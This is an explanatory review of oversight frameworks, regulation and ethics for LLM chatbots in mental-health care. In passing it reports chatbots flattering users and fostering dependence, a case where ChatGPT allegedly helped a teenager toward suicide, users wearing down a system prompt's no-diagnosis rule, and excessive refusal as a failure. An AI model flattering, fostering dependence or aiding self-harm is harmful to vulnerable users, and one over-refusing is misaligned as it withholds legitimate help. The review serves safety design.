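# Clinical oversight and ethical safeguards for foundation models in digital mental health

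## What the frameworks are and what they respond to

Digital mental-health services deliver psychological support through software, from mood trackers and self-help courses to chatbots. More and more run on a foundation model, a large model that one company trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. Researchers, professional societies and companies have proposed frameworks for supervising these services. A framework here is a set of rules about what the software may do, which clinician checks it and when, and who steps in if a conversation turns dangerous. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* describes the need for oversight as urgent because chatbots are entering mental-health settings faster than regulators and institutions are building it.

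### The model and its three settings

The foundation models used in mental health are nearly always large language models (LLMs). Triantafyllidis, Segkouli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders* that an LLM converts words into numbers, weighs which words in a passage matter most, and predicts the next word. It uses billions of adjustable values, which its developers tune on books, websites and scientific papers. The model produces a reply to a person in distress by repeating this prediction many times, and nothing in the process itself checks the reply against a clinical guideline.

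*The Opportunities and Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Lawrence, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes general-purpose LLMs such as ChatGPT from domain-specific ones, which developers usually make by fine-tuning a general model (training it further on curated material). Fine-tuning makes harmful output less likely but does not rule it out, and nobody has read an LLM's reply before the model produces it. Older chatbots posed less of a problem because their developers wrote the replies in advance, so careful editing dealt with most of the technical risk, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

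Services use these models in three settings, which differ mainly in the clinician's role. In the first, the model drafts material for clinicians. It summarises a session, writes a note or helps with a case formulation, the clinician's working account of a patient's difficulties and why they persist. *Clinical Reach into the Cognitive Space (CRITiCS)* predicts that this kind of work, rather than "artificial intelligence therapy", will be the main use in complex services. The evidence is also strongest here. The systematic review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* found general-purpose models most promising for documentation and summarising, and much less convincing for risk assessment, crisis response and therapeutic interaction. Drafts can still contain errors, however. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health* (Wang, Zhou and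 Zhou, 2025) describes a comparison of eleven LLMs that summarised counselling sessions, where the errors included false entries about suicide risk.

A patient who already has a therapist may also use a chatbot between sessions to practise a technique or log symptoms. *Governance-ready AI in mental health* (Balcombe, De Leo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which users of one AI-supported programme described it mainly as a complement to face-to-face therapy. In this arrangement, the therapist is not in the chatbot conversation and may never see it.

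Some people without a clinician use purpose-built products, and many use a general chatbot. Refoua, Gigi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* that these chatbots have become major providers of mental-health support in practice, although nobody designed or validated them for it.

### How many people use them

The most detailed figures are for young people. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. It found that 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people nationally, had at some point asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The team's earlier survey, reported in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), put the share at 13.1%.

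The later paper presents this as a rise over one year and dates the earlier survey to 2024. The earlier paper gives the dates as February and March 2025, which would make the interval eight or nine months. The wording of the questions also changed slightly. The growth seems to be in occasional use. In the earlier survey, 65.5% of users sought advice at least monthly, compared with 42.8% in the later one. These users made up about 8.6% of all young people in the earlier survey and 8.2% in the later one, so regular use hardly changed.

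For oversight design, the survey's findings on disclosure may matter more than its headline result. Of the young users, 63.3% had told nobody about their chatbot use, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. Those who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to use a chatbot, but McBain and colleagues found no sign that they were more likely to tell anyone. A clinician can therefore be treating a patient without knowing that the patient regularly gets advice from a chatbot. More than nine in ten users called the advice at least somewhat helpful, but the researchers treat this finding with caution because chatbots tend to flatter users.

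Estimates for adults vary more. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites estimates of 24% and 35% in two larger US samples, 49% among 499 US adults with a past or present mental-health condition, and 38% in a similar Dutch group of 771. By comparison, *Chatbot Safety* (Insel, 2026) puts the share of US adults in outpatient therapy at 13.4%. The comparison is loose because chatbot use can mean a single question rather than a course of therapy.

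Average usage figures also don't reflect the heaviest users. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* (Torous, 2026) cites phone data from more than 6,000 young Americans. Their median use of generative AI apps, for any purpose, was under a minute a day, but a small subset spent more than 40 minutes.

### Acute and cumulative harm

One of the two main kinds of harm is most likely to build up in that small subset. The distinction between the two kinds comes from a 2026 *JAMA* article by Nelson, Kalinich and Torous, which Balcombe and colleagues summarise and extend.

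Acute harm, or Type I, comes from a single response or a brief exchange. For example, a user discloses suicidal intent and the chatbot gives unsafe information. A reviewer can see the failure by reading the exchange, and developers can test for it and correct the system.

Cumulative harm, or Type II, builds up over many exchanges. Balcombe and colleagues give the example of a user who, over several weeks, consults a chatbot before every decision, describes it as the only one who understands, and keeps postponing contact with a clinician. A reviewer could read every message and find none to flag. Balcombe and colleagues class one sycophantic reply as a Type I event, and a pattern of such replies across sessions as Type II harm.

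*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes something similar from psychiatric practice. It reports that a minority of users drift over days or weeks towards delusions or suicidal crises, and that people can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from others without any overtly unsafe message. Long use can also make acute harm more likely. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards become less reliable in longer conversations. In one case from the paper that fits both categories, a 16-year-old in California died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The chatbot allegedly gave him practical help at the end.

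*Affective AI Safety* (2026) divides the slower harms into those that emerge within an extended conversation and long-term ones that shift a person's expectations and emotional judgement without the person noticing. If that is right, a service that waits for users to complain will miss the long-term harms.

Nobody knows how common these harms are. Balcombe and colleagues acknowledge that claims about acute harm rest largely on empirical work, while the proposed mechanisms of cumulative harm are mainly theoretical. The literature describes many possible harms but contains far fewer measurements of them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* counted 22 types of risk and harm across 32 conceptual papers.

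### From supervising therapists to supervising software

Psychotherapy already uses clinical supervision to catch errors. An experienced therapist meets regularly with a trainee or less experienced colleague to review their cases, sometimes with recordings of the sessions. The supervisor can tell the trainee to change course, and usually carries some responsibility for the trainee's patients. Supervision covers whole encounters, and it also teaches the trainee, who applies the corrections in the next session. Morrin draws a similar comparison with the training of doctors, whose examiners watch a full interview with an actor or patient, often dozens of turns long, rather than grading only the last sentence.

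An LLM fits this arrangement badly. Unlike a trainee, who sees a limited number of patients, has professional duties and can lose the right to practise, a deployed model has no licence and may be in thousands of conversations at once. Any flaw can recur in all of them. For this reason, the Society for Digital Mental Health's *Responsible Integration of Generative AI and Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026) calls for purpose-built systems to meet higher standards of evidence.

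The frameworks adapt supervision in two ways. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a clinician checks each output, ideally before it takes effect. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself, while clinicians set its rules, receive alerts and review selected conversations. If a patient writes late at night that she has stopped taking her medication, a human-in-the-loop system drafts a reply, but she doesn't receive it until someone has read it, perhaps the next morning. A human-on-the-loop system answers within seconds, but a clinician learns of the exchange only if the system raises an alert or somebody later picks that conversation for review, so harm could happen before anyone looks.

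Having a clinician check every output suits note drafting, because the clinician has to handle the note anyway. This is much harder to sustain for a chatbot that talks to patients around the clock, so those services tend to use on-the-loop oversight instead. People who use general chatbots without a clinician mostly get neither kind of oversight.

Torous warns that the label "human-in-the-loop" can serve as symbolic reassurance, and would not accept it as a safety claim without a description of who is responsible, what information they have, when they step in and what power they have to change a patient's care. Requirements like these explain why the proposals are often called sociotechnical. They treat staff, duties, workflow and law as parts of the safeguard, along with the software. For example, a program that scans messages for danger may flag the right one at two in the morning, but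 the safeguard still fails if the operator has nobody on shift or the person on shift has no authority to contact the patient.

### Four proposals

Malgaroli, Schultebraucks and colleagues (2025) call their approach "sociocultural-technical". Their article, *Large language models for the mental health community*, starts earlier than the others, with the question of whose lives the data represent. It names five areas of work:

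- a global repository of clinical data for training and testing models;
- ethical settings for their use;
- more refined diagnostic categories;
- attention to culture during development and deployment;
- digital inclusion, so that access is equitable.

It also calls for new roles such as the digital navigator, a staff member who helps fit digital tools into everyday care. The cultural part directly affects safety. Wang and colleagues found reports of models that performed worse in dialects, offered no locally appropriate resources or gave incorrect hotline information, which is a serious fault in a crisis.

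*Position* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, 2025) proposes two frameworks, SAFE-i and HAAS-e. SAFE-i (Supportive, Adaptive, Fair, and Ethical Implementation) is a set of guidelines for building and running a system, covering data, model engineering and real-world integration. The guidelines call for experts to label training data for urgency and severity, recommend open-source models because outsiders can examine them, and require pilot programmes before deployment and automatic triggers that pass high-risk cases to professionals. HAAS-e (Human-AI Alignment and Safety Evaluation) is a scheme for evaluating the resulting system. It sets four criteria (trustworthiness, fairness, empathy and helpfulness) and proposes four scores.

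The empathy score combines how the reply compares with the user's stated concerns and how it compares with the user's emotions and the judgement of expert counsellors. For the cultural score, experts rate how well the reply fits the user's background. The personalisation score measures how well the reply draws on the user's history with the system. The last score, for actionability and safety, is the probability that a user who receives a given response does what it recommends, P(action taken | response).

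This is the most concrete attempt among the four proposals to turn therapeutic values into numbers, and it shows how difficult that is. Badawi and colleagues describe the last score as the likelihood of a *beneficial* action, but the formula counts only whether the user complied. Persuasive bad advice would score well unless somebody judged the advice separately. The personalisation score rewards a system for recalling earlier conversations, so a chatbot that a lonely user has come to depend on could score very well. Morrin, by contrast, wants developers to recognise when memory and personalisation are doing more harm than good.

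GenAI4MH has a broader evidence base. Wang and colleagues reviewed 79 studies published between October 2019 and September 2024 and sorted the ethical problems into four categories: data privacy and security, the accuracy and fairness of model output, user safety, and governance, which includes consent, ethics approval and continuing oversight. The review suggests that developers rarely act on such concerns, since only six of 20 studies of therapeutic tools included any explicit safety measure. It also found that existing legal and policy frameworks give little guidance on whether developers, platform operators, clinicians or users should be liable for harm.

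The Society for Digital Mental Health published its paper in March 2026, after consulting clinicians, researchers, patient organisations and developers. It classed fifteen common beliefs about these systems as supported by the evidence, unsupported or dependent on context. One theme is that a confident, fluent reply is not evidence of clinical reliability. The Society also asks the industry to align its financial incentives with clinical integrity rather than speed to market. It holds that a tool that delays someone from seeking help, or gives them a false sense of progress, can do as much damage as one that harms them directly.

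All four proposals keep a role for people in care and include fairness across groups and cultures. They agree less on how large the model's role should be. Badawi and colleagues want LLMs to be "co-creators" of care, while the Society for Digital Mental Health describes a supportive role. SAFE-i, GenAI4MH and the Society's paper also call for a route from the software to a human during a crisis, but none specifies how many clinicians a service needs for that or how quickly one must respond. Narrower proposals address single stages of the work. For example, SAFE-AI and MIND-SAFE cover the system's role and limits, "alignment plausibility" covers ethical review, and the US therapy company Grow Therapy has a process for reviewing conversations after release.

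The four frameworks are mostly conceptual. None comes with a trial of the full framework, and Badawi and colleagues list randomised trials and adversarial testing as future steps. Evidence for the components is also limited. In Wang and colleagues' review, 70 of the 79 studies were proofs of concept or simulations, and Torous cites a separate review of 60 studies of ChatGPT in mental health, of which only three were controlled trials.

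The Eva system illustrates the gap between specified and working safeguards within one product. Balcombe and colleagues present it as an unvalidated research case and list the state of each safeguard. The lead author is also a founder. The prototype already tells users that it is not human, asks their consent before it remembers anything, and lets them set the pace. Suitability screening, crisis escalation and clinician oversight exist only as specifications.

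## Setting the system's role, limits and users

Before a service launches, its operator has to decide what the system may do, for whom, and how far it may act without a clinician. The law sometimes decides part of this, as in the US states that restrict AI therapy, but the operator decides most of it. Later safeguards depend on these decisions, which largely determine whether clinicians can work in the loop or only on the loop.

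### Stages of autonomy

Much of the vocabulary for setting a system's role comes from *Large Language Models Could Change the Future of Behavioral Healthcare* (Stade et al., 2024), which describes three stages of autonomy and compares them to the automation of cars. At the assistive stage, the model does a narrow task for a clinician, such as drafting a note. At the collaborative stage, it suggests treatment plans or therapy content, which the clinician selects from and adapts. At the fully autonomous stage, the model assesses and treats patients without direct clinical oversight.

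These stages measure only how much a clinician is involved. A chatbot that gives sleep tips on its own and one that treats suicidal depression on its own would both count as fully autonomous, although only a mistake in treating depression is likely to be fatal.

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in August 2026, proposes a scheme that covers both autonomy and the consequences of a mistake. The FDA stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and it has not said whether it would need new legal powers to act on the ideas.

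The proposal described in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) rates each function of a device on two axes. The first is autonomy, which has four levels: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous. The second is how serious the consequences could be, from limited to severe, if somebody relied on an incorrect output. Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, a risk-management standard for medical devices that assesses risk by the probability and severity of harm. Autonomy stands in for probability because an incorrect output is more likely to do harm when fewer people are checking.

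*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, even though the software only supplies information in both cases. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

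An output can direct action without words such as "should" or "recommend", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive, according to the law firm Hall Render's summary, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Innolitics adds that the FDA would look at realistic conversations, since a chat that starts with general information can drift into instructions. The agency may also rate patient-facing functions as riskier because patients can't check the output.

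### Placing three systems on the grid

These examples come from general medicine, so placing mental-health systems on the grid takes some inference.

A note drafter is assistive and largely non-directive, provided that the clinician who saw the patient reads the draft before it enters the record. Most errors would have limited consequences, but a false or missing entry about suicide risk could have severe ones, especially if another clinician later relies on the record. The drafter would become more directive if the operator let it suggest a diagnosis or a risk rating. Hall Render notes that some documentation tools may fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction, in which case the agency would not review them.

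A between-session coach is harder to classify. If the therapist picks the exercises and reads a summary before the next appointment, the arrangement is collaborative, and the coach mostly directs actions the therapist has already approved. If the therapist never sees the conversations, the same software operates almost autonomously. The consequences of a mistake also depend on the patient. A badly chosen breathing exercise rarely matters, but a coach that encourages someone with an eating disorder to track meals more strictly could do serious harm.

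A stand-alone therapy chatbot for depression is fully autonomous in Stade and colleagues' scheme, and its mistakes can be severe. Its level of activity on the FDA's grid is less clear. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists prescribing medication and initiating a set of clinical orders as examples of autonomous action. The chatbot does neither, but the words it produces are the treatment. A manufacturer could argue that it only informs or directs the patient, while a reviewer could reasonably hold that it delivers care by itself.

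The grid also seems better suited to acute harm than to cumulative harm. Its consequence axis concerns reliance on an incorrect output, but a person can become dependent on a chatbot even if its outputs are correct. A companion-like product that never gives bad advice could therefore score low while its users withdraw from other people. Reviewing whole conversations would help only partly if reviewers look for drift towards instructions and not for growing dependence.

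### Objections to the grid

The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026. It received more than 500, with competing views, according to *GenAI*, a news report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using two axes but objects that neither manufacturers nor reviewers have a consistent basis for placing a device on them. The FDA explains that a disclaimer doesn't make an output less directive, but the Chamber wants positive criteria and worked examples from different clinical fields. Its objection seems sound, because a stand-alone AI therapist is difficult to place.

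The Chamber also worries about abrupt lines between categories. If a small difference in how a manufacturer describes a device leads to a much heavier burden, manufacturers may design around the line instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber wants requirements to rise gradually, and it doesn't want the grid to become an unofficial classification system alongside the legal one. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert, likewise says it is unclear how the grid relates to the three existing device classes and how much evidence the FDA would expect in each region.

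The Chamber's objection about patients is weaker, at least for mental health. The Chamber argues that the FDA shouldn't presume higher risk merely because the user is a patient, and should instead consider whether adequate safeguards apply before an output influences a clinical decision. That is reasonable for a tool that collects information for a future appointment. But a therapy chatbot influences the patient as soon as she reads the reply, with no clinical decision in between at which someone could catch a mistake. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers and model suppliers, which would bear the cost of stricter rules.

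Provider groups argued that developers should be accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

Lenz's more basic objection is that the FDA's paper doesn't discuss how to write design requirements for a system whose outputs vary, even though manufacturers normally derive their pass marks from such requirements. For a therapy chatbot, "be supportive but do not act as a therapist" would be too vague, because testers couldn't say exactly when the system had broken the rule.

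### The advisory committee's hypothetical therapist

Nine months before the discussion paper, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to consider a stand-alone AI therapist in some detail. *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (FDA, 2025) reports that the agency had by then authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental-health condition, so the committee worked from a hypothetical product.

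FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes it as a prescription device, built on an LLM, that imitates conversation with a human therapist. It treats major depressive disorder in adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. The imagined patient has a diagnosis and is sometimes tearful because of growing stress. She or he has consistently refused therapy but is willing to try software at home. The FDA then asked the panel about four changes:

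- selling the device over the counter to people who already have a diagnosis;
- letting the over-the-counter version diagnose and treat depression without a health professional;
- extending that version to several conditions related to sadness;
- offering the device to people aged 21 and under.

Members thought the prescription version could widen access, especially in rural and under-resourced areas, but they wanted a clinician involved at several points. Before prescribing it, a clinician should assess the patient fully, including for substance use and metabolic conditions that can contribute to psychiatric symptoms. The clinician and patient should also have a plan in case symptoms get worse. During treatment, the prescriber should receive information about how the patient uses the device.

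Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist on the panel, compared this to prescribing a drug. Craven (2025) quotes him in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* as feeling "some obligation for whether this is working for them". Other members wanted clinicians to review conversations and patients to have a way to reach a person. Ray Dorsey, also on the panel, thought this was almost certainly necessary at the first stage, before anyone considered letting such devices run on their own.

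According to the FDA's minutes, the committee considered all three over-the-counter versions significantly riskier, with concern rising from one to the next. For people who already had a diagnosis, members would consider over-the-counter use only for mild depression, and even then they wanted evidence as strong as for supervised use and a reliable way to verify the diagnosis. They considered autonomous diagnosis substantially riskier because it requires ruling out other conditions, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, which they believed AI systems could not do reliably as of November 2025. They considered the version for several conditions the riskiest because a second illness would be easier to miss and poorer patients might be treated by a chatbot while others saw a person.

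Members disagreed on whether a clinician's involvement would make over-the-counter therapy acceptable. Omer Liran wanted a provider to monitor the chatbot. Jessica Jackson thought it was too early for automated over-the-counter therapy, even with oversight, and said the FDA would first have to define therapy. Dorsey wanted years of safety data from thousands of people.

The proposal for younger users troubled the panel most. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say." For prescribed use, members supported continuous clinician oversight, strict limits on use and large paediatric trials, and Jackson suggested that the app should switch itself off after a set time. Members were strongly uncomfortable with any over-the-counter or autonomous use by younger users.

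The committee also called for a common way to describe a device's impact and autonomy. Andrew Trister of the health-technology company Verily had suggested adapting the six levels of automation that engineers use for cars. The two axes in the later discussion paper closely resemble what the committee asked for.

A manufacturer can avoid much of this scrutiny by calling its product a wellness tool. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI told the committee that the company's consumer app, Ash, supports people with stress and relationship problems and repeatedly tells them that it can't diagnose. He argued that existing rules already cover the main risks of such products. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Users largely determine a product's role, whatever label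 the company chooses. Covington notes that the discussion paper doesn't settle which functions count as medical devices.

### SAFE-AI and Eva

The FDA's grid classifies a product, but an operator also has to decide whether the product suits a particular person. SAFE-AI (Screening, Alignment, Facilitation, and Evaluation of AI-Enhanced Interventions) addresses that decision. Haber and colleagues developed it for clinicians who introduce generative AI to their patients, and Balcombe and colleagues apply its four stages to Eva, their research prototype.

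Screening establishes whether AI support fits the person's needs and goals or whether they need human care. Alignment then tailors the system to that person, including its role, emotional intensity, privacy settings, crisis pathway and oversight. Facilitation is the support itself, such as grounding exercises, information about symptoms and help moving to human care. Evaluation monitors for acute harm, growing dependence and unequal results across groups.

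Grouped by the stage that each fits best, Eva's nine features look like this:

| Stage | In the prototype | Only specified |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | None | Suitability screening and sorting by risk |
| Alignment | A stated non-human role with limits; separate, opt-in memory; visual symbols for giving consent | Oversight by clinicians and digital navigators |
| Facilitation | Pacing and depth under the user's control | Prompts for reflection and signals of uncertainty; crisis escalation |
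| Evaluation | None | Logs of high-risk events and analysis of transcripts |

The four features in the prototype affect how Eva talks and what it remembers. The five missing features would screen out unsuitable users, slow down unsafe agreement, bring help in a crisis and show whether someone was getting worse. Eva therefore can't yet carry out the screening or evaluation that SAFE-AI requires, and nobody has shown that the four existing features work as intended.

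Balcombe and colleagues acknowledge that the lead author's role as founder could bias their judgement of how feasible and safe Eva is, and they call for independent testing. The team shaped the design using more than a year of informal feedback, including from people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Such a system may feel safer to people who helped design it than to others, so the team wants later tests to include users who had no part in the design.

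The use of SAFE-AI has also changed. Haber and colleagues wrote it for a clinician who already has a patient. Balcombe and colleagues propose to validate Eva's screening against clinicians' assessments, which implies that the software would do at least some of the screening. That is a much harder task for the protocol than helping a therapist decide whether to recommend an app.

### MIND-SAFE and limits outside the model

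Once a person has been admitted, the system has to keep to its role in every reply. Boit and Patil (2025), in *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots*, propose a design for this called MIND-SAFE (Mental Well-Being Through Dialogue – Safeguarded and Adaptive Framework for Ethics). Each message passes through several layers:

1. The input layer searches for phrases such as "I want to end my life", and a small classifier gives the message a risk score. Above a set threshold, the system provides crisis numbers or alerts a therapist, and the message never reaches the LLM.
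2. If the message is below the threshold, other small classifiers identify the user's intention and mood. Negative self-talk, for example, could trigger cognitive restructuring, a technique for examining and revising unhelpful thoughts.
3. A dialogue manager gathers recent messages and a short profile of the user's mood trends, triggers and preferred coping strategies. The profile comes from a database that doesn't keep full conversations. The manager can also retrieve material on established therapies.
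4. The LLM receives this material together with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that developers write with therapists. The prompt sets the role, tone and boundaries, including a ban on diagnosis.
5. An ethical filter checks the LLM's reply before the user sees it.
6. Therapists oversee a feedback loop that updates the system over time.

MIND-SAFE is a conceptual design. Boit and Patil propose to compare it with a baseline model but report no results, so the value of any single layer is unknown.

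Calling the system prompt an "inherent ethical governor" overstates what a prompt can do. A prompt is text that the model processes along with the user's messages. An instruction not to diagnose makes a diagnosis less likely but can't rule it out, because the model's reply also depends on the rest of the conversation. Some users will try to get around the instruction, and others will weaken its effect without meaning to. For example, someone who asks in twenty different ways whether their mood swings sound like bipolar disorder may eventually get a diagnosis.

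According to Innolitics, the FDA's proposed tests would have manufacturers check whether a device stays within its scope under adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation and gradual drift over many turns. A prompt may also stop working even if nobody edits it, because an update from the model supplier could change how the device responds to the service operator's instructions. Hall Render points out that the foundation model can influence when a device refuses a request, and that the manufacturer may have little access to information about that model.

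In MIND-SAFE's first layer, ordinary software rather than the LLM decides where the message goes. Once the score passes the threshold, the LLM never receives the message, so a user can't persuade it to carry on. UpDoc, a clinician-supervised product that the FDA cleared in December 2025, is a related example from general medicine. Innolitics describes it as conversation on the outside with a deterministic protocol on the inside. The model can vary its wording, but fixed rules govern the clinical part.

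An outside limit can also fail if a user hints at suicide without using alarming language, because the risk score may stay low and the message will then go to the LLM. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these messages but also interrupt more people in no danger. Balcombe and colleagues note that users can experience an abrupt redirection as rejection, and excessive refusal would count as a failure under the FDA's proposed tests.

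Software also can't enforce every limit. A developer can write exact rules for who may log in, how long a session may last and which actions the system may take, and code outside the model should enforce them. "Be warm without encouraging dependence" can't be written as an exact rule, so it has to go into the prompt, with filters and human review to catch some of the failures.

### Who gets screened out

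Suitability screening is supposed to keep out people the system could harm. Balcombe and colleagues would direct people in acute crisis or with signs of psychosis to human care. Craven reports that Goodman, on the FDA's panel, would have started with milder depressive symptoms and excluded people with suicidal thoughts. A service that followed all this advice would mainly serve people with mild problems, who need it least.

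Deciding whom to exclude is difficult because some of the people at higher risk could also benefit most. Balcombe and colleagues suggest that destabilisation may be more likely in people who are lonely, traumatised, neurodivergent or socially isolated, or who have had psychosis before. They also list loneliness, trauma and neurodivergent communication needs among the circumstances where accessible AI support could be most useful. Excluding everyone with any of these characteristics would turn away many of the people who have trouble getting other care.

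Even a fairly accurate screen would make many mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a service and 50 of them are unsuitable. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the screen would refuse 45 of the 50 and admit the other five. It would also refuse 95 of the 950 suitable applicants, so about two-thirds of the 140 people turned away would be suitable. These figures are only an illustration, since Eva's screening doesn't exist yet.

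Screening results can also be wrong or go out of date. Someone who badly wants access may play down their symptoms, and someone who answered truthfully may be in crisis two months later. Zuckerman makes this point about vulnerable users, and it means operators have to repeat the screening during use. The identity controls that the committee calls for address the risk that someone other than the person who passed the screening is using the account.

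People turned away by a mental health service can usually use a general-purpose chatbot on the same phone. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* argues that people's everyday use of chatbots for emotional support complicates the notion of "intended use". A purpose-built service can declare that it is not for people with suicidal thoughts, but this doesn't affect what they do next. If someone it turns away comes to harm while using another company's chatbot, the incident won't appear in its records. Strict screening can therefore improve a service's safety figures without making the excluded people any safer.

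Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth developed the therapy chatbot Therabot, warned the committee against rigid prescription-only or diagnosis-specific rules. According to the FDA's minutes, his reasons included that unregulated models are widely used and that patients often have more than one condition. Responding to the FDA's scenario, the consumer group Public Citizen asked why people with such a serious diagnosis were refusing standard care.

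An operator would need evidence from patients in crisis before admitting them to a supervised system. Jacobson is right that the realistic alternative is often an unsupervised system, but that does not make the supervised one safe for these patients. Evidence on what happens after a refusal is also missing for Eva. Balcombe and colleagues want validation studies to measure completed referrals, which would at least show whether people reached the human care the screen recommended.

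Until such data exist, an operator can treat a refusal as a handover by giving the person a named contact or a booked appointment and later checking that they got there. It can also let someone who is unsuitable for automated therapy use the app for more limited purposes, such as reaching a crisis line, arranging an appointment or keeping a symptom log for a clinician to read.

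## Ethical review and consent

After an operator decides what its system may do and for whom, someone outside the product team should consider whether releasing it is acceptable and what patients need to consent to. Several kinds of body consider these questions, but few can stop a release.

### Who can stop a release

Research ethics committees have the clearest power. In the United States these are institutional review boards (IRBs), and a university or hospital normally can't start a study on patients until one has reviewed it. The board weighs the risks, reads the consent form and can demand changes or suspend the study. A university trial of a therapy chatbot, such as Dartmouth's trial of Therabot, falls under this system. But the board's power covers only the study, not whether a company later sells the chatbot or replaces its underlying model.

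Institutional review boards (IRBs) differ from one another. For *Investigating the Data Management and Practices of Computing Researchers*, Eickman interviewed researchers who build predictive or generative systems for mental health. Their main difficulties included inconsistent IRB protocols and unclear guidelines.

Regulators can keep some products off the market, but they mostly assess safety rather than ethics. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, mental-health tools in the United Kingdom must meet a clinical safety standard called DCB-0129, and the European Union's AI Act requires review before such applications go on sale. In the United States, by contrast, a January 2025 executive order encouraged deregulation of medical AI, including less scrutiny of "general wellness" tools.

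A company can also create an internal veto. Balcombe and colleagues describe an Australian handbook for responsible AI in mental-health support, which lists 13 questions for anyone deploying such a tool. The safeguards it covers include a named clinical authority with veto power. This is a stronger safeguard than an advisory board as long as management can't overrule or replace the clinician when a launch is at stake.

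Advisory boards have no such power. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states that the company's outside experts advise, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. Within months, OpenAI was working on an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic text. All eight council members reportedly warned that it could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. The company continued developing it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, even though its age check at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that OpenAI later postponed the launch indefinitely but said the feature was still coming. The council's advice may have contributed to the delay, but OpenAI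 did not have to follow it.

Professional bodies such as psychologists' associations can discipline members who break their ethical codes, but they have almost no power over software and can't withdraw a chatbot. Bioethicists were also slow to take up the subject. Amitabha Palmer, a clinical ethicist who co-wrote a 2025 Hastings Center report on therapy chatbots, recalls in Kusterbeck's *Growing Ethical Concerns Surround AI Therapy Chatbots* (2025) that "virtually no one had written about it" in 2021.

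Patients usually have the weakest position. Eva, the research prototype, was shaped by informal feedback that included trauma-informed and Indigenous Australian perspectives, but the people who give such feedback can't delay a release. In *Persons or Data Points?*, Skorburg, O'Doherty and Friesen identify a wider tension. Mental-health researchers increasingly want patients to help shape research, but they are also enthusiastic about AI methods that use sensor data and can produce findings about patients without asking them anything.

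### When a product test becomes research

The main US regulation on human research, the Common Rule, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". It applies to studies that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities extend it to their other studies. Separate FDA rules cover clinical investigations of the products the agency regulates, whoever pays for them. A private company that tests a change to its own unregulated chatbot can fall outside both sets of rules.

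Suppose that an operator randomly assigns its patients to one of two system prompts. One prompt tells the model to offer advice immediately, and the other tells it to ask two questions first. The operator then compares how the two groups are feeling a week later. Whether this needs ethics approval in the United States depends largely on who runs it and why:

- If a university runs the comparison with federal money and plans to publish, it is research. An IRB must review it, and patients must consent unless the board waives consent. The board can do so only under several conditions, including that the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable otherwise.
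- If the company runs it alone to choose the better prompt, it will usually count as product improvement and need no outside review.
- If the chatbot is a regulated medical device, the FDA's rules may apply even though the company is private.
- If the company decides to publish only after seeing the results, the position is unclear, and any review comes too late for the patients who took part.

There is a good reason to exempt routine improvement from ethical review. Operators have to change prompts often, sometimes to fix a dangerous fault, and a committee that met monthly would delay the fix. But patients in all four cases face the same risk, and most would probably want the same protection.

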